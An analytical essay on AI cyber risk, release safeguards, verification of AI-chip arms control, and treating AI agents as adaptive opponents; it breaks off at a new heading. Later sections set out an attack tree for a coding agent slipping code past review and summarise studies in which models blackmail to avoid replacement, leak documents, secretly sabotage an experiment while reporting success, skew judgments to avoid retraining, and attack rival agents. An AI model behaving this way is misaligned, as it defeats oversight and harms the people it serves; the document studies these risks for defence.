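Different defenses reduce different inputs to the formula. Prosecution and sanctions reduce W, and agreements between states might too. Patches reduce c, and good backups reduce D. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. AI companies have most influence over c₁, because they decide who can use a model and for what.

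The simplest control is to train the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attempt is therefore about a fifth as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Astra. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, ten would have a 59% chance of getting past GPT-6 Astra at least once. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found jailbreaks for every model it tested (MLex, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*, 2025).

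Refusals work better if the company also watches for repeated jailbreak attempts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it gives its monitoring systems more context on those users. Each failed jailbreak then makes the next one less likely to work, instead of giving the attacker another independent try.

With vetted access, a company gives the full capability only to people it has checked. It can combine vetting with staged release, which starts with a small group and widens later. Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos, giving it first to about 150 vetted organizations that defend software and later releasing a version with strong cyber safeguards to the public.

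The GovAI survey compared three release policies for a model that could help people write elite exploits:

- *Open release.* Anyone can download the weights, and the model has no safeguards.
- *Safeguards.* The company keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse and fixes jailbreaks as it finds them.
- *Early access for defenders.* Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers get the unrestricted model. Four months later, everyone can download it.

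The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that safeguards and early access would each lower the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They thought safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, since stronger groups could get around them or steal the weights. Several doubted that four months of early access was long enough.

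Their doubts are reasonable. Software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Google's security researchers reported in 2021. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 90% of patches for widely used software reach users' machines between two weeks and three months after release. Fixing a flaw and distributing the patch therefore takes roughly two to five months, so a flaw that defenders found on the first day of their head start might still be open on many machines when the model became public. With faster patching, the same head start would protect more machines.

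### Restrictions that slow defenders, and models nobody can restrict

Defenders also use exploit-finding models to find and fix flaws. A planner who thinks only about attackers will overlook this and tend to favor the tightest restrictions. Suppose that under open release, attackers find 20 serious flaws in a year and defenders fix 60% of those before anyone uses them, which leaves eight. Restricting everyone cuts the attackers' finds to ten, but defenders then fix only 20% in time, which also leaves eight. Restricting everyone except vetted defenders would hold the attackers' finds at ten and keep the fix rate at 60%, leaving four.

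The real effect on attackers and defenders is unknown. Halstead and Righetti expect better exploit-finding AI to favor attackers for the first two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. After that, defenders may benefit, since they can use it to check new software before releasing it. A restriction that is useful at launch might therefore do more harm than good a year later, so a company should state in its release policy when it will review the restriction.

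Restrictions on one company's model lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on a set of 70 cyber tasks. That is a gap of about four months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jump to Mythos.

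Suppose safeguards prevent 80% of the added damage until an open-weight equivalent appears. Over a full year, they would prevent 27% of it with a four-month gap and 67% with a ten-month gap. In the round-number example, a four-month gap would reduce the $2.5 billion by about $0.7 billion. That could easily justify the safeguards, but they would mostly delay the damage, and the benefit depends on whether defenders use the extra time.

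Survey respondents judged safeguards using a policy description in which open-weight models were assumed to be no better than the best ones of August 2024. Their answers apply to a world where attackers have no good alternative to the restricted model, so they probably overstate what safeguards would achieve now.

### Other attackers, other routes and no attacker

Analysts who study one attack in depth can easily overlook others. Worms are a poor way to make money. The bitcoin accounts linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea used targeted attacks to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. If AI made 1,000 more break-ins succeed each year at an average cost of $5 million, the added damage would be $5 billion, twice that of the worm in the example. A safeguard that checked only for worm-like code would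 not detect these break-ins.

Attackers may also be able to get around the bottleneck of writing elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti excluded worms that adapt after release, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built took over most of its test network through common weaknesses, with no elite exploit. Each route therefore needs its own estimate. If a model fails a test of elite exploit writing, that lowers the estimate only for the route that depends on such exploits.

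Attackers' intentions are also a poor guide to D. Russia designed NotPetya to damage Ukraine, but the malware spread abroad through companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, and also hit businesses in Russia. An estimate based on Russia's aims would have missed much of the damage.

The formula fails when nobody intends an attack. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, so the results may depend heavily on the situation. In a case like AISI's, the user could be a vetted professional with an ordinary task. W would then be zero, which would make the formula's damage estimate zero too.

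## Borrowing from arms control: limiting, counting and verifying

Refusals and vetted access do little against a government that can train its own AI model. Planners who apply the weapon model to states usually look to arms control for defenses.

An arms control agreement needs something countable, such as missiles or kilograms of uranium, and a line between permitted and forbidden uses. It also needs a way to verify that the parties comply. Verification has to be thorough enough to catch cheating without exposing so many secrets that a party would be safer with no agreement.

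### Inspections that reveal too much

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom do so because inspections that prove compliance can also reveal military weaknesses, a problem it calls the trade-off between transparency and security.

In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon, and another rewards it for not doing so. The first state loses the reward if the weapon works, since everyone then knows about it, or if the other state detects the effort earlier. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, the first state complies if:

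(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × R ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance of detection if it doesn't, and R is the reward. G is how much better off the state is with the weapon than if the other state catches and punishes it, and k is the cost of the work.

Suppose λ is 10%, G is 400 and k is 5, so the right-hand side is 35. Suppose also that avoiding an arms race would save the two states a total of 100. The reward has to come out of that 100, and the other state keeps the rest.

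| Chance of detection (τ) | Reward needed | Left for the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 184 | Nothing, so no deal |
| 30% | 95 | 5 |
| 50% | 64 | 36 |
| 90% | 38 | 62 |

If spying alone gives a 10% chance of detection, the states need inspections. But at a 50% chance of detection, the deal fails if the inspectors learn anything worth more than 36 to their own side in a conflict, because that side would gain more by breaking the deal and attacking. Closer inspections give the inspecting side more to lose by breaking the deal, but they also reveal more. If the secrets revealed are worth too much at every level of inspection, no deal is possible, even though both states would have gained from one.

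Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

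An AI inspector would face the same problem. To find out whether a data center is training a forbidden model, the inspector would have to learn something about what its chips are doing, and those chips may also be running military software or holding the weights of a company's best model.

### Uses that look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rated each on two attributes. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to reveal unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

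| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the same rockets and launch sites were used for both warheads and spacecraft. The Americans wanted extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles were kept in underground silos and space rockets were launched from open pads, which made them easier to tell apart. The Americans dropped their demand for extensive inspections, and the two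 sides agreed on their first limits.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right box the "dead zone" and expect AI to belong there. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and states will be reluctant to show that code to a rival because many of their other systems depend on similar software. The one agreement they found in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems.

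This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI software, but a weaker one against limits on AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they did not test whether states can control them. They think most of the technologies they excluded would also be widely used and have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. But an agreement on chips could treat military and civilian uses alike. It would only have to separate very large training runs from other computing, which engineers may be able to do without reading the code.

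### Chips and fissile material

The usual precedent is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. States accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of the state's armed forces.

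AI chips are like fissile material in that few facilities can produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a handful of factories to the data centers that install them. A secret factory for such chips is not feasible today.

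Counting the chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace most of the others but would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 to 100,000. The missing million could therefore supply 10 to 100 such projects, if the chips were comparable and their owners could pool them. The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity for AI had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

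A data center can be easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors can detect past enrichment from dust wiped off a surface, but computation leaves no residue. The main signs of a data center are its power use and cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

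Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But nobody was trying to hide these data centers, and even a site with 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner made a serious effort to conceal it.

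Plutonium and compute differ most in whether the dangerous quantity stays fixed. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A skilled designer can manage with less, but there is a physical minimum. The compute needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling as researchers make training more efficient.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

Several draft agreements would ban training runs above a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

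Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, and the compute needed for a given capability then falls threefold a year. After three years, a developer can match a model trained at that threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute. To cover the new model, the parties have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Threefold a year is close to the standard historical estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold per year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training.

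Estimates that include later stages of training are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it combined results across capability levels. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.) In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

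Epoch AI's estimate is the best for planning, because it covers all stages of training and its range reflects how poor the data are. The next table shows what it implies after three years for an agreement with an initial threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach the new threshold, running at about 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | New threshold (FLOP) | Time needed with 1,000 chips |
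|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²⁴ | 1 month |
| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10²¹ | 6 hours |

Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips. Inspectors and informants would still have years to find it at the historical rate, and a month at Epoch AI's best guess.

The table may be too pessimistic about a world in which the ban holds. Some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a newer type of model was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A small hidden cluster would miss some of these gains. Developers also save compute by training small models on the output of larger ones, but a ban would stop new large models from appearing. However, *The Economics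 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that researchers limited to small runs might get better at using them, so a cap on compute would not end progress.

A fixed threshold eventually fails whichever rate is right, so an agreement needs a procedure for lowering it. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors might verify compliance by interviewing the fairly small number of people who can do such work, but interviews would no longer be enough if AI systems could do the research themselves.

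### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors have to check that declarations of how chips are used are true and that there are no undeclared uses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways of doing this. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips that log their activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

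Suppose a company declares that its chips spent the week answering customers' questions. Inspectors could pick random pieces of the declared work, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Power readings would show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If 1% of the pieces were false and rerunning always exposed a false one, inspectors who sampled 300 pieces would catch at least one false one 95% of the time. Ideally the inspectors would learn only whether the declaration was true, which would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

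Parts of the verification system don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff for a secret project.

One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors monitor declared data centers continuously, as the IAEA increasingly does at nuclear sites. If the monitoring could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This fallback would probably work, but the owner would lose all income from those chips.

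Every proposal also needs a size threshold below which clusters are not monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at distributed training, which joins separate clusters into one large run. The draft treaty would monitor clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s, or about two servers. That reduces the danger from distributed training but greatly increases the number of clusters that must be found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden clusters will become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring declared clusters does.

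### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't verify an agreement may turn to threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A state that saw a rival trying to build AI powerful enough to dominate others could start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing the data center. Each side would expect this, so neither would try to build such AI. The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

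In Coe and Vaynman's model, sabotage is one of the costly things states do when they have no agreement. Sabotage could also help enforce an agreement. Barnett, who wants an agreement, thinks it would need credible deterrence and might require force in extreme cases.

Critics, including analysts at the research organization RAND, object that the nuclear parallel is misleading. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas here it threatens to strike first, at a project whose progress is hard to judge from outside. Suppose 50 of a rival's 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. They will flag 45 dangerous runs and 95 harmless ones, so if the state sabotaged every flagged run, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless. Each mistake could start a wider conflict, and even a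 successful attack might only delay a project that had kept copies of its work elsewhere.

Hendrycks has replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. Very large AI projects are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service, and nuclear powers deterred each other for decades without agreeing on exact red lines. He also argues that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, so it is safer to make the threat of sabotage explicit and agree on its limits.

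The last point gives governments a persuasive reason to talk about sabotage before a crisis. The claim about visibility holds for projects with tens of thousands of chips in one place, but weakens as projects need less compute. The threat of sabotage would therefore become unreliable at about the same time as inspections. Unlike inspections, the threat also gives states a reason to hide their data centers.

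### Export rules and talks between the United States and China

The United States already restricts AI chips without an international agreement. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of export controls, restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and it revised the controls a year later (BIS, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access*). A January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, but BIS began to withdraw it that May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

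Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The same law firm reports that since November 19, 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a license to go into data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to rented chips abroad. If that is right, chips are still a bottleneck, and the weapon model's focus on them is justified.

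But an export rule, unlike arms control, limits only the other side and gives it no reason to accept inspections. It may also make chips harder to count. Barnett recommends that governments encourage customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, because rented chips stay in a few large data centers where officials can find them. The November rule discourages Chinese customers from renting, and some may turn to smuggled chips instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers used the chips, narrower restrictions might replace some of the bans.

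Talks between the two governments have been modest so far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements.

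None of this limits the number of chips or provides for inspections. It resembles Vaynman and Volpe's recommendation for technologies in the dead zone, to restrict what states do instead of what they own. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites precedents such as the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers without limiting the ships themselves. The weakness of such rules is that a state usually learns of a violation only after the damage is done. Even then, a promise of human control is hard to check, because outsiders can see a strike but not whether a human decided on it. The incident channel is more useful for now, since it needs no inspections and could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

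### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with arms control is weakest once a model exists. Dismantling a warhead eliminates it, but a deleted model may survive in another copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so limits on chips can prevent dangerous models from being made but can do little to stop people from using them afterwards.

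Private companies also do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. This makes an AI treaty harder to enforce but not impossible, since the Outer Space Treaty already holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

AI's broad civilian value is a more serious obstacle. A country can give up enriching uranium to bomb grade and still run nuclear power stations. Klyman and Piliero see no comparable line between peaceful and harmful AI systems. Barnett proposes banning only the training of more advanced models and letting people go on using those that aren't catastrophically dangerous. That would preserve today's benefits but give up whatever better models might have brought.

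Describing AI as a weapon may also speed up the arms race it is supposed to prevent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers use the idea of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. It adds that AI is a way to support or automate decisions, not a weapon in itself. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, warns that comparisons with nuclear attack encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the original arms race so dangerous.

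Coe and Vaynman's condition suggests that officials make an agreement harder to reach when they call AI a decisive weapon, and easier when they call it a danger to both sides. The deal in the earlier example needed at least a 28% chance of detecting cheating. If leaders come to believe that advanced AI would give its owner twice the advantage, G rises from 400 to 800 and the minimum chance rises to 72%. If they come to believe that a race would be twice as costly for everyone, the savings from a deal rise from 100 to 200 and the minimum falls to 8%.

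The best case for the comparison is historical. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet under the START treaties they let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites. The Americans also shared the idea of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from using a warhead without a code. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, still recommend that the United States and China share safety technology in the same way. The two countries control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

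Governments could start counting AI chips before they agree on any limit. Barnett proposes that they locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location and keep chip production concentrated. None of these steps would stop a company from training a model today. But if governments wait until they want a limit, too many chips may already be in places they can't trace.

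## Planning against an AI system that adapts to the defense

The adversary model treats the AI system itself as an opponent. It applies when a company is already running a dangerous system on its own machines, with passwords and permissions that staff gave it. Limits on chips may stop a developer from training such a system, but they do nothing about one already in use.

To build an adversary model, a planner lists the opponent's goals, knowledge, access and possible actions. The planner then works out the opponent's best reply to each possible defense and chooses the defense that leaves the least harm after that reply.

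A coding agent at a software company is one example. Its developers rewarded it for changes that went into use, so the planner assumes its goal is to get changes past human review. It has access to the information in the company's files, which may include a description of the monitoring. It can write code, run tests and read the team's chat. The list of actions it could take with this information and these abilities is longer, and security engineers usually draw it as a tree.

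### Attack trees and insiders

An attack tree has the opponent's goal at the top and branches into the ways of reaching it. If a route needs several steps, the planner multiplies their chances of success, as in the weapon model. If there are several routes, the planner uses the chance of success on the best one, because the opponent will choose it. For accidents, which are spread across all the routes, the planner uses the average instead.

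| Route to using code without review | Chance of success | After the company secures its passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Find a reviewer's password (30%) and use it without setting off an alarm (50%) | 15% | 1% |
| Hide the change inside a very large one | 10% | 10% |
| Edit the list of files that need review | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the three | 10% | 5% |
| Best route for an opponent | 15% | 10% |

Securing the passwords cuts the average by almost half but the opponent's chance by only a third, because the agent switches to hiding its change inside a large one. More work on passwords would not lower that chance any further, so the company should improve its review of large changes. The table also assumes a single attempt. An agent that could try all three routes without getting caught would have had a 27% chance of succeeding before the passwords were secured.

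Insider-threat analysis assumes that the opponent already has access. Banks make two employees approve a large transfer, and some require staff to take holidays because a substitute may notice anything they were hiding.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies similar thinking to Claude. It lists eight routes by which a model with wide access inside an organization could raise the risk of a later catastrophe. In some, the model acts slowly and quietly, for example by doing safety research a little worse than it could or by planting data that would influence later models. In others, it copies itself out of the company or tampers with a government's decisions. Anthropic would consider such harm very unlikely from models that couldn't reliably do complex technical work and whose output people reviewed closely, but "highly plausible" from models that did the work of senior technical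 staff with very little oversight.

Planners often add two worst-case assumptions. The first is that the opponent knows the whole defense except for passwords and random choices. Cryptographers have designed ciphers under this assumption since the nineteenth century, and it suits an agent that can read the company's documentation. The second is that the opponent has hostile goals. A planner can doubt both assumptions and still use them to find which defenses would fail if the model turned out to be untrustworthy.

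### Why terrorists have no fixed probability

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of a deliberate release of each of 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each choice terrorists might make, and a computer model combined the estimates along a tree of events. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method in a 2008 report and advised the department not to base decisions on the method until its faults had been corrected.

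Some of these were plain mathematical errors. The more basic objection was that the method treated terrorists like a natural disaster. A hurricane doesn't change course because a city has built a sea wall, but terrorists watch the defender, so their choice depends on the defense that the estimate is supposed to guide. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

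The committee offered three kinds of model that would produce such an output. In one, the defender invests, the attacker responds to what it can see, and the defender then reacts with the resources from that investment. The committee also saw value in exercises where a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related criticism the same year in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. He argued, among other points, that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose that losing either of two power stations would cost $10 million, and that an attack would succeed 90% of the time at one and 10% at the other. A planner who considers them equally likely targets calculates an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10, or $5 million per attack. But an attacker who can tell which station is weaker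 always picks that one, which raises the expected loss to $9 million.

The weapon model's formula, W × c × D, has the same weakness whenever a safeguard changes what attackers choose to do, for example when hackers who can't build a worm turn to targeted break-ins.

Barry Ezell and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that fixed probability estimates are still useful alongside other methods. That seems right for forecasting next year under the present defenses, but wrong for choosing between defenses, which is what the department needed to do.

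### One guard and two targets

A small game shows how much the assumption can matter. A company has one reviewer, who can watch either its payment system or its website. A strike causes no loss if the reviewer is watching its target. Otherwise, a strike on the payment system causes a loss of 10, and a strike on the website causes a loss of 4.

Suppose the strikes are accidents, and 20% of them hit the payment system and 80% hit the website. An unwatched payment system adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected loss per strike, and an unwatched website adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The reviewer should watch the website, which leaves an expected loss of 2 per strike.

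If the reviewer always watches the website, an opponent who sees this will attack the payment system and cause a loss of 10. If the reviewer moves permanently to the payment system, the opponent will attack the website and cause a loss of 4. The company can do better by having the reviewer choose at random each time. If the reviewer watches the payment system with probability p, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) from an attack there and 4 × p from an attack on the website. The opponent will choose the target with the larger expected loss, so the company should make the two equal. That gives p = 10/14, or about 71%, and an expected loss of about 2.9 for either target.

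| What the reviewer watches | Loss from accidents | Loss from an opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the website | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Always the payment system | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| The payment system with probability 10/14, otherwise the website | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Compared with always watching the website, random watching raises the average loss by 0.9 if the strikes are accidents and lowers it by 7.1 if they come from an opponent. If q is the probability that there is an opponent, always watching the website gives an average loss of 2 + 8q, which exceeds the 2.9 from random watching once q is above about 11%. A planner who thinks an adaptive opponent is unlikely may therefore still want to prepare for one.

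This is a simple case of adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks named in 2009. The planner puts probabilities on what the opponent is like and uses them to work out its likely moves.

Random watching works only if the opponent can't tell where the reviewer is looking. If it can, it strikes whichever target is unwatched, and the company's best option is to watch the payment system constantly and accept a loss of 4. An AI system has the same advantage if it can tell which of its actions someone will check, or whether it is in a test.

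### Models facing replacement

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems behave like such an opponent comes from simulations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at an invented company. In the main version, researchers instructed the agent to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the agent with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

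The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. In other versions, they removed the conflict over goals or the threat of replacement. They also tested whether the agent would leak secret documents to a competitor.

| Version | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | 96% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
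| Blackmail, with only the threat | 86% | 73% | 66% | 0% |
| Leaking documents, with only the goal conflict | 57% | 100% | 73% | 99% |
| Either, with no conflict and no threat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 never used blackmail just to avoid being replaced, but it almost always leaked documents to serve a goal in its instructions. That looks more like following an instruction too far than trying to survive. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain, because it usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement had the same goals. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the story it was given.

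The last row supports the adversary model, since these models did harm only when the scenario gave them a reason to. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%, so a written rule was a weak defense. But the researchers had deliberately removed the honest options, and they had revised the scenarios to make two of Anthropic's own models misbehave more often. The rates therefore don't estimate how often models would do harm in ordinary office work.

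At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes one that comes close. A volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code.

### Secret sabotage and biased judges

Lynch and colleagues also put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory, for 20 runs each. Each model played a research agent whose team leader had overruled its objection to an experiment on another AI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it planted a file of zeros where the training program would find it. The training then ran normally but had no effect, and Gemini reported success.

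Kimi K2.6 made one secret change. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, 20 for each model, although all ten sometimes interfered openly. Zero secret changes in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14% for any single model.

Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that models respond to the consequences of their actions. AI judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The judges had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, and the right answer was always non-compliant. One version of the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train the behavior out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74%. When the prompt said that developers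 would train against "compliant" transcripts instead, the error rates fell to 17% and 3%.

Misreading can't explain this difference, because the transcripts were identical. Ambiguity did contribute, since Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 7% with a stricter definition of compliance, though the model often refused to give a label at all. Four judges from other companies were wrong only 1–14% of the time in the version that threatened refusals, but Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about, and other models might bend the rules on different topics.

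### Agents with conflicting tasks

AI agents can adopt hostile tactics without having a hostile goal. The three Claude agents that deployed self-replicating malware against each other each had the ordinary job of converting the same program to a different language. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports 120 runs of up to four hours for each of several models.

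They then adapted to each other's defenses. One planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's watchdog would leave it alone. Another disguised a script that killed competing programs as a system health monitor. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though the Mythos agents often locked the others out first.

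A security team that found this would be right to treat the agents as opponents for the moment and cut off their access. But a planner who concluded that the agents wanted to harm the company would miss the easier remedy, which is to give the agents compatible tasks and tell each one about the others.

### Models that recognize tests

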